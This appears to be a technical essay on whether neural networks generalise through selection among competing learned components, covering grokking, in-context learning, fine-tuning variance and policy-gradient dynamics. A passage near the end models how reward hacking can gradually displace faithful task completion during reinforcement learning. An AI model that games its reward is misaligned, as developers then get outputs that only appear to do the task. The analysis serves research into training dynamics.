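Quartz and Sejnowski (1997), in *The neural basis of cognitive development*, dispute the selective account of brain development altogether. They argue for neural constructivism, the view that experience guides the growth of new structure. The best evidence that the brain overproduces synapses and then prunes them had come from a 1986 study of rhesus monkeys, in which synaptic density peaked at two to four months of age and then fell sharply. But a larger study in 1994 found that density in the monkeys' prefrontal cortex stayed high until puberty and then declined slowly. Pruning can hardly explain what a young monkey learns with its prefrontal cortex if little of it happens there before puberty. The evidence for people was even weaker, because the only published synapse count outside the visual areas had no data between the ages of one and five.

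A similar objection applies to artificial networks. The number of weights is fixed, but training can build a component that did not exist at the start. If gradient descent assembles that component in response to the data, the data have helped to shape it, and selection explains only part of the result. Francis Crick, the co-discoverer of the structure of DNA, made this point about Edelman's simulations. They began with a confused mass of connections and ended with distinct groups, and Crick thought the change too great to call selection of groups. Most of the change belonged to the second term of Price's equation, which covers changes in the items themselves.

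Crick also complained that selection among synapses "would describe almost all theories of neural nets". Garson replies that the idea has content if one distinguishes selection from construction. Selection requires several existing structures to compete, so that one gains and the others lose, whereas in construction, activity causes a new structure to form. On this view, to show selection in a network, an experimenter has to find the losing components as well as the winner.

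Another objection is that the structures selected in the brain do not copy themselves. Fernando and colleagues accept this for groups of neurons, and conclude that Edelman's theory is selective in Price's sense but not Darwinian. For synapses, they argue that one that only gets stronger has not produced a separate copy, but allow that the formation of new synapses could come close to real replication. Price did not see a lack of copying as a defect, since he meant his equation to cover even someone choosing a radio station by turning a dial. *Function Forms from the Symmetry Between Order and Disorder* likewise holds that selection needs only a repertoire to choose from.

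Copying makes a large difference to what selection can find. Fernando and colleagues illustrate this with RNA, a chain molecule related to DNA. A chemist would need at least a billion random chains, each 100 units long, to have an even chance of finding one with a particular function, and far more for some functions. In simulations with copying and mutation, a population of 10,000 molecules typically reaches its target in about 100 generations, or a million molecules in all. Copies let a search keep a good solution while trying variations on it. A network has only one set of weights, so it depends more on the components it already has or can reach by small improvements.

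### The two watchmakers

Complex components can still accumulate without copying if their parts hold together. The economist and computer scientist Herbert Simon (1962) explained this in *The Architecture of Complexity* with a parable about two watchmakers, Tempus and Hora, whose watches have 1,000 parts each. Whenever the telephone rings, the watchmaker has to put down the unfinished piece, which falls apart. Tempus builds each watch in one go. Hora first makes stable subassemblies of ten parts, then joins ten of these into a larger subassembly, and ten of the larger ones into a watch. Each of Hora's watches therefore takes 111 assemblies of ten pieces (100 + 10 + 1), and an interruption destroys only the one in hand.

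Suppose that the chance of an interruption is 1% for each part added. Tempus finishes a given attempt with probability 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 43 in a million, while Hora finishes a given subassembly with probability 0.99¹⁰, or about 90%. Simon estimated that Tempus would take about 4,000 times as long per watch. The exact figure is nearer 2,000. If *p* is the chance of an interruption, the expected number of additions needed to complete *n* pieces in a row is

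[(1 − *p*)⁻ⁿ − 1] / *p*.

For *n* = 1,000 this is about 2.3 million. For *n* = 10 it is 10.6, and 111 such assemblies take about 1,170 additions. At one addition per second, Hora needs 20 minutes for a watch and Tempus needs 27 days. Simon's figure is too high because it counts only five parts per attempt for Hora, which is the average number lost when an interruption occurs. Most of Hora's attempts succeed and use all ten parts.

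Hora's advantage depends on how often the telephone rings. With a 0.1% chance of interruption per part, Tempus takes only about one and a half times as long as Hora. Simon warned against taking the numbers literally, but concluded more generally that the time a complex form needs to evolve depends on how many stable intermediate forms there are.

The parable helps explain which complex components are available for selection to act on. Some get finished because their parts survive disturbance, while others that would work equally well never do. In a network the disturbance comes from further training, which can undo a half-built component before it is useful. The parable does not involve competition between designs, since a watch that ran ten minutes fast would gain as much from stable subassemblies as an accurate one.

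### The argument in steps

These ideas can be combined into an argument about trained models:

1. At some stage of training, a model contains several components that fit the data so far but follow different rules.
2. Updates strengthen the components that lower the loss or raise the reward.
3. Only components that persist from one update to the next can accumulate strength.
4. On a new input, the strongest relevant component largely determines what the model does.
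5. *Conclusion:* the model therefore follows the rule of its strongest surviving component, and nobody needs to assume a built-in preference for that rule.

Step 1 is a factual claim that does not hold for every network. Ahuja and colleagues found the hierarchical and linear rules coexisting in their transformers, and experiments on circuits provide further cases. Step 4 is a simplification, because several components can contribute to one output.

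Transformers that learn to form questions show how the argument is meant to work. A component that represents phrases helps a network predict words in sentences of every kind. By the time the network has to turn "The man who is tall is happy" into a question, that component may already be strong because it helped predict other sentences. This would explain why Ahuja's transformers learned the hierarchical rule reliably only when they also had to predict the statement. A bias toward short grammars would explain it too, so the result does not favour selection over bias.

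The argument resembles B. F. Skinner's theory of operant conditioning, in which an animal begins with many weak tendencies to respond to stimuli and reward strengthens some of them. In *What Darwin Got Wrong*, Fodor and Piattelli-Palmarini (2010) describe these tendencies as competing for strength and call Skinner's theory and Darwin's virtually identical, because each consists of a random generator and a filter. Piattelli-Palmarini had earlier used selection as an explanation, but by 2010 he was attacking it. The attack concerns traits that always occur together and exposes the main weakness of the argument above.

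### Selection of and selection for

Hearts pump blood and make a thumping noise, and both traits spread if animals with hearts leave more offspring. The philosopher Elliott Sober (2010), in *Natural Selection, Causality, and Laws*, says that there was selection *of* both traits but selection *for* pumping only, because pumping, not the noise, caused the animals to survive and reproduce. Sober illustrates the distinction with a toy that contains large red balls, medium yellow ones and small green ones. When a child shakes it, the balls drop through layers of holes that get smaller toward the bottom. Only the green balls reach the lowest level, so the toy selects them, but for their size rather than their colour.

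Fodor and Piattelli-Palmarini deny that natural selection can draw this distinction. Sober sets out their reasoning as follows. To say that there was selection for pumping and not for noise is to say what would have happened if one had occurred without the other. Such a statement can be true only if an agent had one of the traits in mind, as an animal breeder might, or if there are laws about which traits selection favours. Natural selection has no mind, and there are no such laws, because what helps an animal depends on its circumstances. So there is never selection for one of two traits that always occur together. Fodor later denied that the book says this, though Sober quotes passages in which it does.

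Sober accepts that selection is mindless but rejects the claim that it has no laws. There are laws of gravity even though the gravitational force on the earth depends on the position of every other body. Evolutionary biology also has general results, such as that in certain populations where males outnumber females, there is selection for producing daughters. Experimenters can also separate a heart's pumping from its sound. They could muffle the sound and let the heart pump, or stop the pumping and keep the sound, and see which change harms the animal.

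Harnad, in *On Fodor on Darwin on Evolution*, gives the same answer for learning. An animal rewarded for choosing green triangles may be choosing green things, triangles, or only things that are both. The rewards are consistent with all three, but an experimenter can find out which is true by offering a green circle and a red triangle.

These replies succeed against Fodor and Piattelli-Palmarini, but they do not show that selection explains generalisation. Selection can act on the heart's two traits because they affect survival differently, whereas coextensive rules have no such difference. Harnad's experimenter can discover which rule the animal follows, but the rewards did not favour that rule over the others. If a network has a separate component for each of two rules, and both are equally useful, then *w*ᵢ is the same for both and the covariance in Price's equation is zero, so there is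 selection for the right outputs but not for one rule over the other.

Ebtekar and colleagues describe the extreme case, a population of all possible functions, which never does better than chance. Biologists face the same gap. Frank (2026), in *Generalization as the great leap in evolvability*, treats natural selection as a learning algorithm, with past environments as its training data, and asks which of many equally fit solutions a species will reach. Frank proposes that simple solutions are easier to find because they occupy larger regions of the space of possibilities, which is the kind of bias that random weights show.

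### Supply and stability as biases

If selection doesn't favour one coextensive rule over another, something else must determine which one the model ends up with. The deciding factor could be supply, if one component starts stronger or is the only one present. The New York Review of Books, discussing *What Darwin Got Wrong*, mentions the biological equivalent, a trait that spreads because no other variation was available. The deciding factor could also be stability, if further training weakens one component and leaves the other intact.

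An advocate of inductive bias can fairly answer that both of these are biases, since each favours one rule when several fit the data equally well. This refutes any claim that selection explains generalisation without bias, but not the argument's stated conclusion, which is only that there is no built-in preference for the winning rule.

A language model's supply of components at the start of fine-tuning comes from pretraining, and different text would have given it different components. A researcher may therefore learn more from the pretraining text than from the architecture about why the model adopts a particular rule. Pretraining also required some bias to choose between rules that fit the data equally well, but that bias need not have favoured the rule that wins in fine-tuning. For example, a network might have an innate tendency to build components that track who is speaking, and training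 on stories might turn these into a character that behaves in a particular way when a user asks for help, even though nothing in the initial network favoured that behaviour.

A rule's stability, likewise, need not depend on its content. If a rule relies on a circuit that the model also uses for many other tasks, further training on those tasks keeps the circuit intact, and the rule survives with it. The resulting bias toward that rule comes from the shared circuit.

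A rule can also be stable because of its content, and then the two explanations merge. For instance, solutions with a low learning coefficient tolerate many small changes to the weights, and simple rules often have this property. If such solutions also persisted better under further training, a selective account would reduce to a bias toward simplicity. But they may not, because training moves the weights in particular directions, and a solution that tolerates random changes may not survive changes in those directions. An explanation can also be selective even when internal features matter, as the London Review of Books' *It Got Eaten* points out about Darwinism.

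### Where the predictions differ

Inductive bias and selection are easiest to tell apart in their pure forms. Under pure inductive bias, the architecture and training algorithm favour a particular rule. Under pure selection, they favour no rule over another, and the outcome depends on which components earlier training supplied and which of them persist.

| What changes | Innate bias toward the rule | Selection from an acquired supply |
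|---|---|---|
| Random seed | Most seeds lead to the same rule. | Seeds agree if they start from the same supply, and may disagree if they don't. |
| Earlier training | The same rule wins after different earlier training. | Adding, removing or strengthening a component in earlier training can change the winner. |
| Diversity of tasks | Extra tasks matter only if they contain evidence against the rule. | Extra tasks that use a component favour its rule, even if they never test that rule. |
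| Rules with equal reward | The favoured rule wins even if its component starts somewhat weaker. | The component that starts stronger or persists better wins. |

Agreement between seeds is weak evidence for either explanation, because a strong innate bias and a shared supply both produce it. A better experiment would fine-tune many copies of one pretrained model with different seeds, then repeat this with models pretrained on different text. If an acquired supply determines how models generalise, copies of the same model should mostly agree and models with different pretraining should often disagree. In the study of 278 language models, the pretraining seed mattered more than the fine-tuning seed. But all 278 were pretrained on the same kind of text, so the differences must have come from the random starting weights or the order of the data, and only the effect of data order is acquired.

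Experiments that vary earlier training or task diversity need a similar precaution. Extra data may contain examples that decide between the rules, in which case both explanations predict a change, so the added tasks must be ones on which the rules agree. Harnad's comparison of evolution with a child learning grammar describes variety that supplies such evidence. Harnad thinks a few years of speech leave the child's grammar undetermined, while four billion years of varied environments gave natural selection many chances to separate traits that had once gone together. The selective account also predicts an effect from variety that supplies no such evidence but keeps one component in use.

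The most direct test uses rules that earn equal reward. A researcher could prepare two versions of a model, one in which the component for rule A starts stronger and one in which the component for rule B does, and train both on data that fit the two rules equally well. If both versions learn A, the training process favours A strongly enough to overcome B's head start. If each version learns the rule whose component started stronger, supply determined the result. By varying the head start until the result changes, the researcher could also measure how large an advantage in supply the innate bias can overcome.

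## Competition between learned components during training

Researchers can follow a competition between components by saving copies of a network, called checkpoints, during training and examining each one. Most of this work uses small networks and artificial tasks, because researchers then know which rules fit the data. When one component displaces another, the cause may be either a head start or a fixed preference in the training method.

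### Three meanings of stability

A component can be stable in three senses. It persists if it is still there after further training. It is robust if the network behaves the same after small changes to its weights. It recurs if networks trained from different random seeds also develop it. Selection requires persistence, which neither robustness nor recurrence guarantees.

*The Lifecycle of the Spectral Edge* (2026) compared a network that had learned a general algorithm for nested brackets with one that had only memorised its examples. Shifting the first network's weights hardly changed its output, while even small shifts disrupted the second. The general algorithm also persisted when training continued without weight decay, a standard penalty on large weights.

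*PolyPythias* (2025) compared ten training runs at each of five sizes of the Pythia language models and found the results largely stable across seeds, with some exceptions. But a component that recurs across seeds may not persist through training. In *Natural Ungrokking*, Li and Sreedhar (2026) trained three small language models on the same web text with different seeds. All three learned a rule about pronouns and later stopped following it.

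### Grokking and efficient circuits

The most detailed explanation based on competition is of grokking, the late switch from memorising to generalising. A standard task is modular addition, in which the network receives two whole numbers from 0 to 112 and must give the remainder when their sum is divided by 113. The network trains on some of the 113² = 12,769 possible pairs. It soon gets the training pairs right, but it gets the other pairs right only much later.

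Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, attribute this to two circuits that both fit the training pairs. One memorises the answers, and the other computes the sum. Training minimises

*L* = *L*_data + (*α*/2)‖*θ*‖²,

where *L*_data measures the fit to the training pairs, ‖*θ*‖² is the sum of the squared weights, and *α* is the strength of weight decay. Even when every answer is right, *L*_data keeps falling as the network becomes more confident, which means giving the correct answers higher logits, the raw scores that it converts into probabilities. Higher logits usually need larger weights, and these raise the second term. Varma and colleagues call a circuit efficient if it produces high logits with small weights.

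Suppose either circuit alone could give each correct answer the same logit, but the squared weights sum to 900 for the generalising circuit and 1,600 for the memorising one. *L*_data is then the same for both, but the penalty is 450*α* for the generalising circuit and 800*α* for the memorising one. Training can therefore lower the loss by strengthening the generalising circuit and weakening the memorising one, even though the model already gets every training answer right.

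On this account, three conditions together are enough to produce grokking:

- One circuit generalises and another fits the training data without generalising.
- The generalising circuit is more efficient.
- The generalising circuit forms more slowly.

Varma and colleagues checked this in a simulation with two fixed tables of answers, one for memorising and one for generalising, in which training adjusted only the strength of each table. With all three conditions in place, memorisation's head start delayed the more efficient generalising table but did not stop it, so performance on new cases improved late. When they made the generalising table less efficient, it never took over. When both tables could grow equally fast, performance on new cases improved at once.

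The losing circuit does not always disappear. Suppose that multiplying all of a circuit's weights by *c* multiplies its output by *c*^*κ*, as in a simple network with *κ* layers. The weight-decay penalty for a circuit at strength *w* is then *w*^(2/*κ*) times its penalty at full strength. With *κ* = 1 and the penalties above, the total penalty for a fixed combined strength is lowest when the generalising circuit supplies 64% of that strength and the memorising circuit 36%. With *κ* of 2 or more, it is lowest when the generalising circuit supplies all of it.

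The account also explains why the amount of data matters. A memorising circuit needs larger weights to store the answer to each added pair, whereas a generalising circuit already gets the pair right, so its weights need not grow. Generalising should therefore become more efficient than memorising once the data set passes a critical size.

Varma and colleagues derived several predictions from this and tested them on small transformers. They first trained networks on pairs with random answers, which could only be memorised, and compared them with networks that relied almost entirely on the general algorithm. As the data set grew, the memorising networks needed larger weights to reach a given logit, while the generalising ones did not.

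They also predicted that a network could lose its general rule. They trained networks on all the pairs until they generalised, then continued training them on a small subset. Below a certain subset size, accuracy on the remaining pairs fell sharply to near zero, and the strength of weight decay made almost no difference to the final accuracy. This result, which they call ungrokking, is the best evidence for the account. They only removed examples, so no new data contradicted the general rule.

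Near the critical training-set size, the theory allows either one component to dominate or a mixture to persist. Varma and colleagues trained 200 networks on between 1,500 and 2,050 training pairs, and at least 6 ended with middling accuracy, which suggests a mixture. This is modest support, because the theory did not strictly require this outcome and few runs showed it.

A fixed preference for small weights therefore determines the outcome of this competition, and the competition explains the delay. The preference comes from weight decay, which is part of the training algorithm and so counts as an innate bias. It is not a bias toward the general rule, because it favours memorisation when there is too little data.

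Varma and colleagues acknowledge that weight decay can't be the whole explanation, because networks sometimes grok without it. *Grokking Is Conditional and Fragile* (2026) trained networks with about 12,000 weights to add numbers modulo 10. Without weight decay, 20% of the runs grokked, compared with 27% at a decay of 0.01, 90% at 0.1 and 0% at 1.0, which was strong enough to prevent learning. Varma and colleagues suggest that gradient descent itself has a weaker bias towards efficient circuits, which adds to the effect of weight decay.

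Later measurements mostly support an important role for weight decay. Across 297 runs that grokked, *Quantifying the Memorization-to-Generalization Transition* (2026) found that the time before generalisation began was proportional to weight decay strength to the power −0.64, so ten times the decay would cut that time by a factor of about 4.4. *The Weight Norm Sets the Grokking Timescale* (2026) found that, at a fixed strong decay, networks grokked when the overall size of their weights had fallen to about 49. That size varied by less than 1% over a tenfold range of learning rates, though the time to grokking changed sevenfold.

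The efficiency account does not explain one result in *Late-Stage Generalization Collapse in Grokking* (2026). Networks trained without weight decay learned to generalise, then lost the ability after about ten million steps on the same data. The bracket network kept its algorithm without weight decay, so this collapse either does not always happen or can take longer. *A Spectral Theory of Grokking* (2026) notes that several mechanisms may operate together, depending on the loss, architecture and training method.

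### Selection among neurons

Competition can also change how many neurons a network uses without changing the algorithm it learns. In *Grokking Can Be Steered*, Sager, Vilimelis Aceituno and colleagues (2026) trained networks on addition modulo 31. With ordinary training, the first layer had the equivalent of about 154 active neurons out of 256. When they rescaled the gradients so that every neuron received a learning signal of the same size, the number rose to 254. The network still used the same algorithm, and its test accuracy fell only from 99.8% to 97.6%.

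Under ordinary training, weight decay shrank neurons with a weak learning signal faster than learning grew them, and about 84 ended up nearly unused. In a simplified model that Sager and colleagues analysed, each neuron grows in proportion to its current size, so early differences persist. With equal signals, all neurons grow by the same amount and the differences fade. This is selection in which the losing neurons can be identified, but the winning and losing neurons did not represent different rules.

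The result still affected robustness and later learning. The network with more active neurons tolerated random deletions better. But when the researchers retrained both networks on subtraction, the one with many unused neurons needed 640 passes through the data, while the other needed 1,540, slightly more than a network starting from scratch. The unused neurons accounted for about two thirds of the difference, so components that lose the competition on one task can help a network learn the next.

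### Rivals that share parts

Two strategies can help each other before one displaces the other. In *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning*, Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2025) trained a two-layer transformer to label handwritten characters. Each sequence showed two characters with their labels, followed by a third character to label. One of the first two always belonged to the same class as the third, and each class kept the same label throughout training.

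The network could therefore find the right label in two ways. It could match the third character to one of the first two and copy that character's label, which is in-context learning. Or it could remember which label belonged to the class and look for that label in the sequence. To see which strategy the network was using, the researchers swapped the two labels. In-context learning then gives the swapped label, while the memory strategy gives the label from training. The network relied on in-context learning early in training and later switched almost completely to memory.

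The two strategies shared the second layer, which copies a label from the sequence to the output, and competed over the first. When Singh and colleagues inserted the final second layer into earlier checkpoints, the networks behaved much as they had without it, except at the very start of training. The change of strategy came from the first layer, whose parts switched from attending to the preceding item to attending to their own position.

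This sharing explains why the losing strategy, in-context learning, appeared at all. As the memory strategy slowly formed, it supplied a part that in-context learning needed. On data that only in-context learning could solve, a new network learned very slowly, but it learned quickly once the researchers gave it the second layer of a network that had ended up using memory. They repeated the test with second layers from a network for which in-context learning had never been useful. Layers taken after roughly 10 to 32 million training sequences helped, but earlier and later ones did not.

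To explain the eventual switch, Singh and colleagues built a small model that learns four lists of numbers, **a**, **b**, **c** and **d**, with this loss:

(*E*₁ + *μ*) × *E*₂ + *α*‖**a** ⊗ **d**‖².

*E*₁ is the error of the in-context strategy, which uses **a**, **b** and **c**. *E*₂ is the error of the memory strategy, which uses **d**, **b** and **c**. The last term penalises having both **a** and **d**, which stand for the rival uses of the first layer. Because **d** is longer than **a**, the memory strategy forms more slowly. If *μ* is above zero, only the memory strategy can bring the loss to zero, so it eventually replaces the in-context strategy. If *μ* is zero, either strategy can do so, and the in-context strategy persists because it forms faster.

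The researchers then looked for training data that would effectively set *μ* to zero. In the original data, the matching character was a different drawing from the one to be labelled, which made in-context learning harder. When they used the same drawing, in-context learning persisted, and it showed no sign of fading in a 12-layer transformer. So a lasting difference in loss had decided the original competition, and speed could decide it once that difference was gone. The test is imperfect because it changed the data rather than one strategy's head start.

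Weight decay can also affect which strategy wins. Varma and colleagues cite earlier experiments by Singh's group in which in-context learning gave way to memorisation when there was no weight decay, but remained strong when there was. *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (2025) likewise explains which strategy wins by a trade-off between loss and complexity. It assumes that training has a bias that more data can overcome, but does not explain how the network implements the trade-off.

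### A rule displaced by a common pattern

Both strategies in Singh's experiment gave correct labels during training. Li and Sreedhar studied a case in which the training text distinguished between the competing strategies. After "Sue cried because", a model that uses the name should predict "she", while one that follows the most common pattern in web text should predict "he". On names like Sue, one of their models scored 94% after 925 training steps but close to zero by step 3,500, although the text still contained evidence for using the name.

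The researchers tracked the average of log *p*(she) − log *p*(he) after girls' names. In the two runs where this measure was reliable, it crossed zero within 100 steps of when the model's answers changed. The models still correctly completed sentences like "Tom cried because", where both patterns predict "he". They had not lost the ability to predict pronouns, so the common pattern had displaced the rule.

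Whether the rule persisted seemed to depend on how often the training text supported it. It persisted in all nine models trained on simple children's stories, where such evidence is common, and in none trained on web text. Li and Sreedhar then edited the stories, replacing "she" with "he" after girls' names. When they replaced every case, the average log-odds of "she" over "he" fell from 3.68 to −2.99, meaning that "she" went from about 40 times as likely as "he" to about one-twentieth as likely.

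Adding evidence to the web text was not enough to preserve the rule, even at three times the frequency found in the stories. The researchers trained new models on the edited text instead of retraining a collapsed one, so the experiment did not test whether a displaced component can return. The added sentences also used different names from the test, so the models had to extend the rule to names outside those sentences.

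Model size also mattered. In the public Pythia models, the rule appeared early and then collapsed in the smaller models, but not in those with 410 million weights or more. Larger models may have room for both the rule and the common pattern, but this is untested. *Copying Before Suppression* (2026) describes a related case in Pythia 160M, where one behaviour fell below chance and then recovered while the overall loss kept improving, so the loss alone can hide a change in which component dominates.

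### Runs that never settle

In *Sometimes I am a Tree*, Qin, Saphra and Alvarez-Melis (2024) trained transformers on English questions that fit both the linear and the hierarchical rule for forming them, so none of the questions distinguished the two rules. The training data also included statements to repeat. The researchers varied these statements and trained 50 networks with different seeds on each mixture.

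Some statements had a relative clause in the middle, as in "The man who is tall is happy". The clause separates the main verb from its subject, so a network that predicts each word benefits from representing phrases. Other statements had the clause at the end, as in "The man sees the dog that is asleep", where nearby words are usually enough to predict the next one. None of the 50 networks learned the hierarchical rule when no statement had a clause in the middle, but the networks strongly favoured it when every statement did.

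Mixtures produced less predictable results. All the networks answered the familiar kinds of question perfectly, but some switched back and forth between the rules on the deciding questions. Qin and colleagues measured this by recording accuracy every 2,000 steps and averaging the size of the change between checkpoints. A network that alternates between 20% and 80%, for example, has an average change of 60 points. The networks with stable accuracy had almost always settled on one rule, so they scored near 100% or near 0%, while others were still switching when training ended.

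Small amounts of data could change the outcome. Adding 1% of statements with the clause at the end made the hierarchical rule much less likely. Networks trained with 99% of such statements and 1% with the clause in the middle consistently followed the linear rule. Without the 1%, the networks followed neither rule and scored about 25%. Those few statements had helped the networks commit to the linear rule, so a type of sentence does not necessarily favour only one rule.

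Qin and colleagues attribute this to diversity, which they measured as the number of different sentence structures among the statements. In the mixture that favours the hierarchical rule, networks given fewer than 5 structures learned those particular patterns and did not extend the rule to unfamiliar ones. Networks given 5 to 20 structures were unstable, and those given 50 or more reliably adopted the rule.

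These results fit the selective account's prediction that an extra task can favour a rule without testing it, since repeating a statement never requires a network to form a question. A preference for short grammars could produce the same effect, but it doesn't by itself explain why networks trained on the same mixture ended at opposite extremes, or why many first followed the linear rule and changed only later. The most likely explanation is that the data and the network's biases favoured the rules about equally, so chance differences between runs could determine which one a network learned.

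### Copies of one model

Models that start with the same components can still disagree after training. McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, fine-tuned 100 copies of BERT, Google's 2018 language model, to judge whether one sentence follows from another. The copies started with the same pretrained weights and differed only in the order of the training examples and the initial weights of a small added output layer.

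On the standard test, all 100 copies scored between 83.6% and 84.8%. The researchers also used a harder test with pairs such as "The doctor visited the lawyer" and "The lawyer visited the doctor". The second sentence does not follow from the first, but a model that relies on shared words will predict that it does. Accuracy on pairs of this type ranged from 0% to 66%. McCoy and colleagues suggested that a network with weak biases can reach many equally good solutions. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) describes a later finding that the better and worse copies lie in separate low-loss regions of weight space.

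This is a problem for the simplest selective account, which predicts that copies starting with the same learned components should mostly agree. The account holds only if BERT's pretraining left the two ways of judging sentences so evenly matched that the order of training examples could determine which one each copy used.

The closest recent counterpart, *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization*, offers some support for that reading. It fine-tuned seven of its pretrained models with 14 seeds each. Models that generalised well or badly did so consistently, and only those in between varied much with the fine-tuning seed. BERT may have been a model of this intermediate kind, although nobody has shown that it was.

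The same researchers tested whether a model's pretrained representations, the internal patterns it uses to encode its inputs, cause the difference. The models had learned facts about the relative positions of cities and then had to calculate angles between them. The researchers trained two poor models to match the internal activity of a good one, and continued this matching during fine-tuning. Accuracy on unfamiliar combinations of cities rose to 28% and 27%. When they trained the poor models to match the good model's predictions instead, accuracy stayed at about 7%. A similar transfer between two versions of Pythia 160M raised accuracy on a different task from 22% to 40%.

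These interventions show that what a model learned in pretraining can determine how it generalises, as the selective account requires, but not that a suitable component was competing with an unsuitable one. When the researchers limited how fast representations could change during fine-tuning, the poor models did badly even on familiar kinds of example, which most of them had learned well without the limit. Ordinary fine-tuning had therefore reshaped their representations to fit the task, which is closer to construction than to selection.

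## How reward changes the odds between rules

The fine-tuned copies of BERT learned from correct answers. In reinforcement learning, what a model learns depends instead on how often it tries each component and how much reward each one earns. A short calculation shows how these two quantities change the odds between rules.

### Two components

Suppose a model uses component 1 with probability *p* and component 2 the rest of the time. The log-odds *z* = ln[*p*/(1 − *p*)] can take any value, and *p* = σ(*z*) = 1/(1 + *e*⁻ᶻ) turns them back into a probability. If the components earn average rewards of *r*₁ and *r*₂, the model's average reward is

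*J* = *pr*₁ + (1 − *p*)*r*₂.

Gradient ascent moves *z* in the direction that raises *J*. A small rise in *z* raises *p* by *p*(1 − *p*) times as much, so

d*z*/d*t* = *ηp*(1 − *p*)(*r*₁ − *r*₂),

where *η* sets the speed of learning. The better component gains, but slowly if the model rarely uses it.

Evolutionary theory has a similar formula, the replicator equation, in which a type spreads in proportion to its current share and its advantage over the average. For two types it is d*p*/d*t* = *p*(1 − *p*)(*r*₁ − *r*₂), so the log-odds change at the constant rate *r*₁ − *r*₂. Gradient ascent has an extra factor of *p*(1 − *p*), which slows rare components most. If time is measured in units of 1/[*η*(*r*₁ − *r*₂)], with *η* = 1 for the replicator equation, a better component that starts at 1% takes 4.6 units to reach 50% under the replicator equation and 108 under gradient ascent, about 95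 of them below 10%. If it starts at 0.01%, the times are 9.2 and about 10,000.

Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026) explain in *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies* that a different training method, natural gradient ascent, follows the replicator equation exactly. This method measures the size of a step by how much the model's probabilities change, whereas ordinary gradient ascent uses the change in the model's parameters.

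They also tested the basic prediction on a small language model, Google's Gemma 3 1B. They first taught it to answer under two names with about equal probability. "Alice" answered questions labelled A and refused those labelled B, and "Bob" did the reverse. When they rewarded correct answers to the A questions, the model answered as Alice almost every time, and its accuracy on the B questions fell from 40% to zero, although the two sets contained the same questions.

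If two components earn the same reward (*r*₁ = *r*₂), the expected update is zero and they keep the odds they started with, whatever their rules do on inputs outside training.

### Ties in the presence of failure

A model usually has worse options too, and these can upset a tie. With several components, each has a logit *z*ᵢ, and its share *w*ᵢ is proportional to *e* raised to the power *z*ᵢ. Barzdukas and colleagues show that gradient ascent then gives

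d*z*ᵢ/d*t* = *ηw*ᵢ(*r*ᵢ − *R̄*),

where *R̄* is the model's average reward. Suppose components A and B always succeed and earn 1, component C always fails and earns 0, and their shares are 30%, 20% and 50%. The average reward is 0.5, so A's logit rises at a rate of 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.15 and B's at 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.10. A pulls ahead of B although both earn the same. By the time C has fallen to 1%, A has 82% and B has 17%. Under the replicator equation, A and B would have kept their ratio of three to two.

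Barzdukas and colleagues prove that the likelier of two equally good components always increases its lead in this way, but leave open how large the lead becomes. In this idealised model, the leader's probability approaches 1. The updates to all the logits add up to zero, so as the logits of the failing components fall without limit, the leader's must rise without limit. The difference between *e*⁻ᶻ for the runner-up and *e*⁻ᶻ for the leader stays constant, so the runner-up's logit remains finite.

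In *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026) reach a similar conclusion and call the collapse onto one option unavoidable. This is slightly overstated, because when every option earns the same reward, none is better than average and the expected update is zero. Some collapse is still normal in practice. In their test on a two-dimensional grid with four equally good regions, a standard algorithm put most of its probability on one region.

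Starting odds can outweigh a difference in reward for a while. Geodesic's *toy models of initialisation effects on rl dynamics* considers a model that can do a task faithfully, with an average reward of 0.8, or by reward hacking (earning reward in a way the designers did not intend), with a reward of 1. Suppose the model starts with 18% faithful attempts, 2% hacks and 80% failures, which earn nothing. The average reward is then 0.164. Each behaviour's logit rises at a rate equal to its probability times the amount by which its reward exceeds that average. This is 0.18 × 0.636 = 0.114 for faithful attempts and 0.02 × 0.836 = 0.017 for hacks, so the model first becomes more faithful. Once failures are rare, faithful attempts earn little more than the average, and hacking gradually takes over unless developers stop training in time.

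### What sampling adds

These equations describe average updates, but a real training run uses only a sample of the model's attempts. Suppose two components both earn *r* and the model makes one attempt per step. If it uses component 1, *z* rises by *ηr*(1 − *p*), and otherwise *z* falls by *ηrp*. The average change is zero, but with *p* = 0.5 and *ηr* = 0.1, every step moves *z* up or down by 0.05. After 100 steps, *z* is typically about 0.5 from where it started, which turns even odds into about 62:38 in favour of one component or the other.

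*Rate or Fate?* (2026) compares this to genetic drift, the random change in how common a gene is in a finite population. Larger batches of attempts and a lower learning rate reduce the drift. Many algorithms also subtract the average reward of a group of attempts before updating the model. If both components earn the same reward on every attempt, the subtraction leaves nothing to reinforce and the drift stops. If some attempts fail, the drift continues, because the component that happened to succeed more often in that group gains.

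Drift can combine with the advantage of being ahead. *A Diffusion Analysis of Policy Gradient for Stochastic Bandits* (2026) examines a choice between two nearly equal actions and several much worse ones. Unless the learning rate is very small, training effectively ends up favouring one of the two good actions at random while it eliminates the bad ones. If it favours the slightly worse action, the better one has to recover from a very small probability. In Geodesic's simulations, two equally rewarded actions started at the same probability, and different runs ended with very different mixtures of the two.

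A component that the model never tries earns no reward. In an experiment from November 2026, *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed*, a model kept earning reward for using a key, which usually worked, and rarely switched to a hammer. Reward training cut the small probability the model gave to the hammer by between a quarter and a half.

### A penalty for leaving the starting model

Developers often subtract a penalty from the reward when the model's outputs become less like those of the starting model. The penalty is *β* times the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two, where *β* sets its strength. If the two components produce distinguishable outputs, and component 1 starts with probability *p*₀, training maximises

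*pr*₁ + (1 − *p*)*r*₂ − *β*[*p* ln(*p*/*p*₀) + (1 − *p*) ln((1 − *p*)/(1 − *p*₀))].

At the maximum, the slope with respect to *p* is zero, which gives *r*₁ − *r*₂ = *β*(*z* − *z*₀), where *z*₀ is the starting log-odds. Writing Δ*r* for *r*₁ − *r*₂,

new odds = starting odds × exp(Δ*r*/*β*).

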